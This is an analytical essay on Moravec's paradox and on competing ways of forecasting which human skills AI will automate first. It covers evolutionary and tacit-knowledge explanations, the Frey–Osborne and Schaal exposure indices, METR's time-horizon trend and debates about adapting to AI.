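People probably combine the two. Zador notes that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose faces they are. Humans also spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so Erdil's account fits people better than it fits colts. If Erdil is right, one better learning method might improve everything robots do, but if Zador is right, engineers may have to find a good starting point for each kind of skill.

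### Does variation between people reveal old skills?

Nobody can measure past selection directly, so Erdil proposes using variation between people as a substitute. He argues that strong selection leaves little variation because it removes the poor versions of a trait. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but he thinks genetic differences could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a task easy when everybody does it about equally well. Erdil infers that machines should master a skill sooner if the best people are far better at it than the typical person after the same amount of training.

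He gives no measurements, but the idea can be tried on chess, walking and mathematics. Chess ratings predict that a player rated *D* points below an opponent will score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, reached a peak rating of 2,882, so a club player rated 1,500 would expect to score one point against him in about 2,850 games. By contrast, the best race walkers cover 20 kilometres at a little over 15 kilometres an hour, about three times an ordinary person's pace. For mathematics, the only figure is Erdil's guess of tenfold.

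Going by these figures, machines should have mastered chess first, mathematics next and walking last. Chess did come first, but robots were walking over ordinary ground before any program did original research in mathematics. The predicted order holds only if walking means coping with ice and rubble as well as people do, or if mathematics means school algebra.

The figures are also not comparable, because they use three different scales and the ranking depends on the scale. The best race walker would beat an ordinary person in every race, and Carlsen would beat a club player in nearly every game. The two gaps are therefore about equal when measured by the chance of winning. None of the figures holds training constant, which Erdil's rule requires. Carlsen has practised far more than a club player, and most people never practise race walking.

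Some tasks clearly break the rule. Nearly everyone can say which of two lamps is brighter and play noughts and crosses without losing, and so can very simple machines. People vary little at these tasks because there is little room to do better, not because evolution has long selected for them. Almost everyone recognises cups and chairs too, yet programs could do this years before they could argue a legal case, a task at which people's skill varies widely. Football players differ enormously even after similar training, so the rule suggests that football will be automated early, while Erdil's own view of physical skills suggests that it will be automated late.

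Biologists have also questioned the claim that strong selection leaves little variation. In 1992 the geneticist David Houle compared 842 published estimates for inherited traits. Traits closely tied to survival and reproduction varied more, relative to their average, than traits under weak selection. Houle did not study human abilities, but his result undermines the general principle behind Erdil's rule.

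A wide gap need not be genetic, either. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, argued that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of what a genius has. He thought a few children happen to find better ways of learning, which lead to better ways still. Growth of this kind would produce large differences even with equal practice. If one student improves by 1% a month and another by 3%, the second is more than ten times as good after ten years, because 1.03^120 is about 35 and 1.01^120 is about 3.3.

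Machines may also master high-variation skills early for a different reason. People notice enormous gaps in ability in chess and mathematics partly because performance can be scored, and a program can learn from the same scores. If checkable answers cause both the visible gaps and the early automation, variation between people could help predict which skills machines master early even if Erdil's explanation is wrong.

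Even the best people may perform far below what is possible. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers can now play much better. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible one would be a more direct sign than variation between people that evolution left a skill unrefined. But nobody can measure that gap until a machine has overtaken people, so it is useless for forecasting.

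### What people know but cannot say

Another explanation is that, until machines could learn from examples, programmers had to work out the steps of a task and write them down. People can state the rules of algebra, but they can't explain how they keep their balance.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Researchers call this *tacit knowledge*. A cyclist may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she stays upright. In Polanyi's time, British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify an accomplice from photographs and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

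Minsky reached a similar view by trying to build a robot that could stack blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard* describes the hundreds of small programs that he, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students had to write for it. One problem was stopping the robot from reusing blocks already in its tower, a mistake adults avoid without thinking.

Earlier, Minsky and Papert (1972) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* that people are bad at describing any of their mental processes, not only vision. They saw little merit in separating perception from the rest of thought. One of their examples was a 1964 program by T. G. Evans for puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", using drawings of shapes. People tend to think they solve these by intuition, but the task stopped looking mysterious once researchers found a way to describe it. The program described each drawing, worked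 out what had changed between A and B, and looked for an answer that changed C in the same way. It did about as well as fifteen-year-olds.

The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gave this explanation its usual name, *Polanyi's paradox*, and preferred it to Moravec's. It explains why perception and movement are hard to automate, since people do them without knowing how. Autor argued that it also explains why reasoning is easier to automate, because people developed logic and mathematics to handle formal problems, so the rules are already written down.

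Tacit skills are often old, so the evolutionary explanation and Polanyi's paradox usually agree. They differ on recent skills that people learn by practice. Polanyi's examples include diagnosing disease at the bedside and classifying insects, which both take years of practice under a teacher. Both are too recent for natural selection to have refined them, so the evolutionary explanation suggests that they should have been easy for machines. Polanyi's paradox suggests that they should have been hard to program, and the history of expert systems supports it. MYCIN, for example, chose antibiotics well, but a doctor still had to examine the patient.

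### Does tacit knowledge still matter when machines learn?

Autor used chairs to explain how learning from examples differs from programming explicit rules. A programmer might define a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back. That definition excludes stools, but a looser one would include tables. A network trained on labelled pictures needs no definition, and people usually can't extract one from it afterwards.

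So the simple version of the explanation, that people can automate only what they can describe, is no longer true. Autor thought this might happen, and in 2014 he described two ways around Polanyi's paradox. Machines could learn from examples, or people could simplify the machines' surroundings. Car factories already used the second method to let robots fit windscreens, because every car arrived in the same position, but people still replaced broken windscreens because each repair is different.

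A revised version of the tacit-knowledge explanation still holds up. Programmers no longer have to describe a skill, but a machine needs examples that contain whatever makes the skill work. A language model can read the whole of a written argument, which is the finished product of a writer's skill, but video of hands at work leaves out what the hands feel, as Brooks objected. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes the related argument that current AI learns mainly from fixed collections of text and images, and that acting in the physical world is a different kind of problem. According to the paper, no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, including separating the egg. Autor used breaking an egg as an example of tacit skill twelve years earlier.

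Driving, which machines now do commercially, is consistent with this, because cameras and other sensors record most of what a driver needs.

### Cases that separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, it helps to look at skills whose age gives one forecast and whose records give another.

| Skill | Age | Could people state the rules? | Recorded examples | When machines did it well |
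|---|---|---|---|---|
| School algebra and calculus | Hundreds to thousands of years | Yes | Not needed | 1960s and 1970s |
| Keeping level in flight | Over 100 million years | Yes | Not needed | 1910s |
| Naming objects in photographs | Hundreds of millions of years | No | Millions | 2010s |
| Writing fluent prose | Thousands of years | No | Trillions of words | Early 2020s |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Millions of years | No | Few | Not yet |

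The ages of these skills do not match the order in which machines mastered them. Autopilots kept aeroplanes level decades before any computer did calculus, and programs recognised objects before they wrote good prose. The columns on rules and examples match this order better, since machines first mastered the skills people could describe, then those with many recorded examples. But five cases chosen by somebody who knows the results are weak evidence, and Narayanan criticised the original paradox for this kind of selection.

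Language models complicate each explanation. The evolutionary one fits the fact that machines became fluent in language, a recent human skill, before they became good at manual tasks, but it doesn't fit the fact that language models also picked up much of the everyday common sense that Moravec had listed as difficult. On Polanyi's paradox, they show that people put far more tacit knowledge into their writing than they could have stated as rules. They also count against Erdil's proxy, because nearly everyone speaks fluently and few people can do research in mathematics, yet models learned to write fluently first.

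Evolution still seems to explain how little experience people need. Someone who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 20. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 100,000 times as many. The robot model π0 is still clumsier than a child of two and a quarter, although it was trained on a little over 10,000 hours of robot data, about as many hours as the child has been awake, as well as data from the web.

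People learn both language and how to handle objects from far less data than machines do, though language is recent and handling objects is old. That fits Erdil's idea that evolution built a good general learner better than it fits Moravec's emphasis on the age of each skill. The factor of 100,000 exaggerates the difference because V3 learned much more than one language, but even a much smaller factor would show that people learn from far less. Language models made up for learning less efficiently because people had already written trillions of words, and nobody has a comparable record of people using their hands.

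Robot companies are now collecting such a record, which will test the explanations. If robots handle objects as well as people do once they have hundreds of millions of hours of recordings that include touch, then the shortage of examples was the main obstacle. If they stop improving well short of human skill despite plenty of data, evolution probably gave people something that more examples cannot replace, such as better ways of learning or a better hand.

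## Forecasting with the paradox: its record and the alternatives

A good explanation of which skills machines master first should help predict which they will master next. Three published forecasts are specific enough to check. Moravec made one in 1998 and Erdil made another in December 2024, both based on the evolutionary explanation. In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They did not use the paradox, so their results show how well a forecaster could do without it.

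Herbert Simon had tried to predict the order long before that. He wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, a line later writers often quote as hype. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original for a study of old AI forecasts and found that Simon had qualified the claim. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face service work. He was wrong about the date by more than forty years but much closer on the order, which he predicted from economics without an evolutionary argument.

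### Moravec's flood

Moravec imagined a "landscape of human competence" in which height represents how good people are at a skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood that had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had since reached the foothills. At that rate, he thought, it would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

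Moravec deserves no credit for predicting success at chess, since Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov. Theorem proving is harder to score. The program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but mathematicians went on doing nearly all original proofs themselves for more than 25 years. The label also covers everything from textbook logic to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, so no single height on the map fits it. If conversation counts as social interaction, the map puts social interaction and theorem proving in the wrong order, because language models could converse fluently by about 2022, before AI had proved any major theorem.

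Moravec might have answered that social interaction includes comforting a frightened patient or sensing that a customer is about to leave, and machines have not taken over such work. But conversation was a large part of what he had in mind, because he expected machines to talk as intelligently as any person once the peaks were covered. He was right that manual dexterity would come late. He also foresaw how robots would learn, writing that big computers at the factory would process large sets of training examples and the results would go into many robots with smaller processors. Physical Intelligence and its competitors now work in much this way.

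### Odds for 702 jobs

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. It described each one with nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do, including ratings for finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and cramped work spaces. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations above 70% employed 47% of American workers, and Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two.

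They trained the program on half of the marked occupations and tested how well it predicted the marks of the rest. It scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. So their opinions were consistent with the ratings, but the test could not show whether those opinions were correct.

The 47% became famous as a forecast of job losses. *Oops* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, presents it as a failed prediction. That is unfair, since Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost, which also depends on wages, laws and public opinion, and two decades from 2013 have not yet passed. According to the New Statesman, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2018 that only 10% of US jobs were at high risk. The OECD's economists looked at what individual workers do, and most jobs include something that is hard to automate.

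The ranking of occupations is easier to check than the total. Frey and Osborne expected automation to spread through transport, office and factory work first, stall until robots became more dexterous, and reach creative and social work last. Their program gave cleaners a 69% chance of automation, although they had hand-labelled the job as not automatable, and gave mathematicians 4.7%. Application software developers got 4.2%, while computer programmers, who also write code, got 48%.

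Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, blames the false premise that computers can only do what a programmer can spell out, and quotes a passage from the 2013 paper to that effect. But the paper also takes the opposite view, that almost any task could already be automated, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks: perception and handling, creativity, and social intelligence. It does rely on the false premise when it discusses creativity, where it describes the main obstacle as stating people's creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. Language models learned a good deal of what people value from what people had written, without anyone having to state those values for a program.

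The two researchers predicted that large collections of code would let programs learn to write software and eventually improve on human programmers. Their own index contradicts this, because software developers score high on originality, which their model had learned to associate with a low risk of automation. By 2023 they were asking whether they had underestimated the near-term effects of automation (Fortune, 2023).

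### Erdil's list and the 2026 results

In late 2024, Erdil expected AI to first automate, partly or fully, the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs neither dexterity nor a human artist, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected programming to be automated early because programmers have left a huge public record of their work and the skill is new in evolutionary terms. He thought managers would keep their posts for social and legal reasons even as AI did more of their work. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists would not have the same protection, since working in person doesn't necessarily require dexterity.

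| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Theorem proving early | AI proved major theorems only in the 2020s, after it could converse |
| Moravec, 1998 | Social interaction among the last, by about 2048 | Too late for conversation, open for face-to-face care |
| Moravec, 1998 | Locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last | Right so far: robots walk well but handle objects badly |
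| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Truck driving soon | Partly right: driverless trucks exist, but people drive nearly all trucks |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Legal writing soon | Largely right for drafts, which lawyers still check and sign |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Mathematicians 4.7%, software developers 4.2% | Badly low as a guide to ability, though people still hold both jobs |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Cleaners 69% | Too high so far: robots fail at many chores |
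| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Physicians and surgeons 0.4% | Right so far for surgeons |
| Erdil, 2024 | Abstract mathematics and research early | Right on mathematics, mixed on research |
| Erdil, 2024 | Software early | Right |
| Erdil, 2024 | Writing, music and digital art early | Right on pictures and songs, unclear on novels |
| Erdil, 2024 | Parts of management early | Little evidence either way |
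| Erdil, 2024 | Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later | Right so far |

The 2026 results in mathematics are the strongest point in Erdil's favour. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. In November it released a proof about matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The proof shows that multiplying two grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer, where the best earlier method needed about *n*^2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) notes that the proof checker Lean confirmed the exponent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came the same month. So did a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published it, wrote that its main ideas were "entirely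 generated by AI". Frey and Osborne had considered mathematicians safe from automation because their job is to develop new principles.

Software has followed the same pattern. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that code is not always good enough to use. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes, and Anthropic reported a best score of 49.1% on it in November 2026.

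The evidence on art and management is thinner. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped a Billboard chart of country music downloads, though a few thousand sales can be enough to reach the top. Earlier that year, Anthropic let an AI model run a small shop, with mediocre results.

Erdil's score looks better than it should because he wrote after language models had succeeded. A week before his essay appeared, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, a test that Erdil's institute had built. Image generators had been popular for two years, and programmers were already using AI every day. Someone could have drawn up the first half of his list from the news, without knowing anything about evolution. The half about mechanics, plumbers and surgeons was a bolder forecast, but two years is a short time to test it.

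Driving counts against the paradox. It depends on evolutionarily old skills, yet Waymo's cars were carrying the public without drivers in 2020, before language models could write a decent essay. Frey and Osborne's method was right about driving.

### An index built on the paradox

Jacob Schaal, an economist at the London School of Economics, turned Erdil's essay into a score for every job in the United States. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three language models rate the 19,000 tasks listed in O\*NET. Each task received 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 the easiest to automate:

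- *Performance variance* (PV): how much trained workers differ at the task, Erdil's stand-in for weak natural selection.
- *Tacit knowledge* (TK): how little unwritten know-how the task needs.
- *Data abundance* (DA): how many digital examples exist.
- *Algorithmic gap* (AG): how little the task draws on things the human brain does efficiently, such as handling objects.

The score for occupation *j* is a weighted average over its tasks:

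E_j = Σ w_i × 0.25 × (PV_i + TK_i + DA_i + AG_i) / Σ w_i

Here *w_i* is 2 for tasks central to the job and 1 for the others. Suppose a job has one central task rated 2, 1, 2 and 2 and one minor task rated 0, 2, 0 and 0. The tasks average 1.75 and 0.5, so the job scores (2 × 1.75 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.33 out of 2.

Management, engineering and science were the most exposed groups, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Among individual occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked highest, and riggers and power-line repairers lowest. The index correlates negatively with Frey and Osborne's, so the two lead to roughly opposite advice. It correlates at 0.72 with a 2024 index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

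The 0.72 correlation is weak support for Schaal's method, though he treats it as a sign that the method works. It means the two indices share about half of their variation, and language models rated the same task descriptions for both. Schaal had nobody check his models' ratings by hand. The models also disagreed with one another (their correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.81), and the weakest model rated only about 60% of the tasks. That model seemed to mark any job with "technician" in the title as easy to automate, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians appeared among the most exposed jobs.

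The argument is also circular in a second way. Schaal told the models to score tasks as hard if they need physical handling, and gave plumbing repairs as an example. He then took the results' agreement with Erdil, who had said that plumbing would be hard, as confirmation. He admits that his examples may have pushed the software ratings up, but thinks this explains little of the agreement.

The index does have an indirect link to the world outside the models. Eloundou's team also used human raters, who largely agreed with GPT-4, and Microsoft researchers later found that people's use of the Copilot chatbot correlated with the team's index at more than 0.7. But chatbot use in 2025 cannot test a forecast about plumbing. The tacit-knowledge factor also conflicts with the paradox, because tasks that take people years to learn score as harder to automate, the reverse of the ordering claim. This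 factor correlates negatively with the other three, and averaging all four hides that disagreement.

### If some physical work stays human

The paradox has also entered economics. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, published a model in 2025 in which AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, the share of national income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changed one assumption. Some essential physical tasks, he supposed, can never be automated, however much computing power there is. Output depends on cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*:

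Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

In a formula of this type, whoever supplies the physical work earns a share β of all income. If β is 0.5 and only people can do physical work, workers keep half of national income forever, no matter how rich the owners of computers become.

The weak point in Bara's argument is the claim that some physical tasks can never be automated. He suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might rule some out, but people already do these tasks with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so they are physically possible. Laws or customers' preference for a human nurse could reserve some work for people, but neither has anything to do with the paradox. Bara accepts that if automating physical tasks is possible but takes a great deal of computing power, growth in computing power will eventually automate them and the workers' share will fall to zero.

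The outcome then depends on how long that takes. In his numerical example, an hour of physical work takes 10^21 FLOP, the economy needs a billion hours of it a year, and the world has 10^22 FLOP a year of computing, growing by 22% annually. Machines take over the physical work after 92 years. But he appears to have mixed up his units. The source he cites puts world AI computing at 10^22 FLOP per second, which is about 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year. With that correction, the wait is about six years.

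A billion hours is also only about 500,000 full-time workers. With three billion workers, the corrected wait is about 49 years. If physical work instead needs only the computing power that the robot model π0 uses, about 10^13 FLOP per second, the computers of 2025 could already have run controllers for all three billion. No such robot workforce exists, and π0 is clumsy. The example mainly shows that computing power is a poor way to predict when physical work will be automated, because the answer can be 92 years, six years or last year.

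### Five tasks and six predictors

Several other properties of a task, discussed in previous sections, might predict when machines will master it: how much recorded data exists, whether a program can check the answers, whether the domain is closed or open, and how much harm a mistake does. Forecasters can also extend METR's trend in the time horizon of AI models on its largely software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

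If the trend continues, the wait until models can do half of all tasks of length *T* hours is

months = 3.6 × log₂(T / 27)

A 40-hour task is about two months away. A task that takes a working month (167 hours) is nine or ten months away, around September 2027, and one that takes a working year (2,000 hours) is 22 months away, in autumn 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured in its original study, the working-year task would come in mid-2030.

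The table applies each predictor to the same five capabilities. "Early" means that a forecaster using only that predictor would expect machines to master the task before most others.

| Capability | Paradox | Data | Checkable answers | Closed domain | Tolerance for error | METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robots | Late | Late | Middling | Late | Middling | Already |
| Open-ended research | Early | Middling | Late | Late | Early | 2027–2028 |
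| Legal argument | Early | Early | Late | Late | Late | 2027 |
| Surgery | Late | Late | Late | Middling | Late | Already |
| Predicting hit songs | Early | Early | Early | Late | Early | Already |

The last column is absurd in three of the five rows. Folding a towel, removing a gallbladder and guessing whether a song will sell each take a person less than 27 hours, but METR's trend comes from software and related work, so it can't be used to predict tasks like these. A forecaster first has to decide which tasks resemble METR's.

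The others more or less agree on surgery. Hospitals have plenty of video from keyhole operations, but the video does not record what the surgeon's hands feel. Results can take weeks to show, and a cut artery is hard to undo. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lack of data, the slow feedback and the mistakes that are hard to undo all come from working on a living body. But in 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders without a person's help, although they came from dead pigs.

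Research is the most useful case for comparing the two forecasts. If the paradox is right, AI should master mathematics and other research at about the same time, because both are recent, abstract skills. If AI instead masters tasks with checkable answers first, proofs should come early and open-ended research much later. The results of 2026 fit the second forecast better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on work that is not. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

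Other tests of judgement have given mixed results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its experimental computing as the best human expert on each of eight open-ended AI research tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. An experiment on a computer gives a result within hours, while a proposal can only be judged by opinion, so the difference between these two tests is some evidence that checkability matters.

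The predictors also give conflicting forecasts for legal argument. Courts and lawyers have published enormous amounts of text, and models write competent drafts, but nobody can check a legal argument quickly. Li adds that some digital work is hard to automate because its consequences can't be reversed or because someone has to be accountable for it. Both reasons apply when an oncologist commits a patient to chemotherapy, even though all the information is on a screen.

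But irreversibility is a poorer predictor than Li suggests. One of his examples is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade, yet programs have made irreversible trades for decades without a person approving each one. Waymo's cars also make irreversible decisions at every junction. Low tolerance for error delayed driverless cars by many years but did not stop them. Li's point about responsibility is stronger, but it concerns who is accountable for a decision, and an AI could do nearly all the analysis behind a treatment plan while a doctor remains accountable for it.

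Almost no person or machine predicts hit songs well, even though streaming services hold vast amounts of data, the charts show whether each prediction was right, and a wrong guess does little harm. The popular version of the paradox implies that a task this hard for people should be easy for machines. An experiment published in *Science* in 2006 suggests why this one isn't. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands, and divided some of them into eight separate groups in which each person could see what others in the group had downloaded. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. Even a perfect forecaster would have failed, because success depended on accidents that had not happened yet. Any list of factors that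 predict which tasks will be easy for machines should therefore include whether the necessary information exists.

### Extending trends or reasoning from difficulty

Erdil distinguishes between forecasting AI by extending the trend in what it can already do and by reasoning from what a task requires, such as data, computing power and feedback. He prefers the second method for anything AI can't yet do, and gives several examples of the first going wrong. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much progress towards human-level ability they had seen in twenty years, extended that rate, and estimated that the rest would take a century or more. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which became central within a decade. Frey and Osborne give another example from 2004, when the economists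 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that anyone could write the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, six years before Google announced its driverless cars.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of what AI will add to the economy shows how the method works. He took about 20% of work as exposed to language models and 23% of that as worth automating, which is 4.6% of all work. Assuming costs on this work fall by 15%, its productivity rises by about 18%, and 18% of 4.6% is 0.8%, close to his published figure of 0.7% over ten years. Erdil accepts the arithmetic for a technology that amounts to better chatbots, but he objects that the exposed share of work will not stay at 20%.

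His alternative also has problems. To estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2030, he starts with the computing power researchers have used so far, which he estimates is at most about 10^30 FLOP, and the most that evolution can have used to find the design of the brain, 10^45 FLOP. He assumes that the amount needed to find an equally good design is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 factors of ten between them. Researchers should cover three more of those factors by 2030, so the chance is 3/15, or 20%, which he halves to allow for mistakes in the model. But 10^45 is only an upper limit. If 10^35 would be enough, the chance becomes 3/5, or 60% before halving. Nobody knows the right number, so the probability doesn't have much evidence behind it.

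Trend-following has done well where a trend exists. METR's time horizons kept growing after 2024, and faster than before. Extrapolation is less reliable at the limits of the measured tasks, where the paradox, or any argument from difficulty, has some use. A forecaster in 2020 could have used such an argument to conclude that improving chess programs were no reason to expect household robots, but not to predict that language models were about to appear.

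### False alarm and false comfort

Narayanan argues in his essay for AI as Normal Technology that the paradox misleads people in two directions. One is toward alarm, which comes from treating reasoning as a single skill that is easy for computers. People who see reasoning this way expect a machine that has mastered chess and mathematics to soon be superhuman at running a company or a government. He thinks this belief has led people to support cutting funding for human scientists in favour of AI, and to fear that political and military leaders will have to hand their decisions to machines. The mistake is to assume that results in closed domains will carry over to open ones, where nobody can mark the answers.

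The other half of the paradox is comforting because people assume that robotics, being hard, will improve slowly and give plenty of warning. The same assumption proved wrong about computer vision. Narayanan's point looks stronger after robot controllers suddenly improved in the autumn of 2026. An apprentice plumber takes a bigger risk by relying on the paradox for a forty-year career than for five years.

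Frey and Osborne's forecast made the same errors in reverse. They concluded that workers would have to acquire creative and social skills to stay ahead of machines, but someone who took that advice in 2013 and became an illustrator or software developer entered the work that AI reached first.

Some alarm about reasoning was justified. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months, and nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released its October results. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains still holds, since a proof checker can verify a proof, but it does little to help mathematicians looking for jobs.

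### Adapting instead of predicting

Narayanan proposes responding to bad forecasts by relying on them less. He argues that even breakthrough technologies take a long time to spread, so societies can respond to the ones that have already arrived. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and policymakers are only now proposing how to respond. He and Sayash Kapoor had made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

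Kapoor and colleagues developed this view in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, their main example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They say many people stop there, when the next question is how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. They also want societies to become better at absorbing harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

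But fast progress leaves less time to adapt. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would then be regulating models that can do tasks about a hundred times as long as when it began. Software can also spread without new factories. Schaal's review of the research cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain some of the fall. But if AI accounts for much of it, the effect appeared within about three years rather than forty.

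The reply is strongest for AI research itself, where the developer is also the user and has no customers to persuade. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the usual delays would do little to slow it. The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly for whether this is happening.

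Adaptation also requires some forecasting. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, so a medical school that waits to see what robots can do will have trained a decade of students by the time it knows. Narayanan's own example depends on a prediction. He says policymakers should have prepared for driverless cars because there was little reason to doubt that the technology would one day work, but many people doubted it for years after the first road tests.
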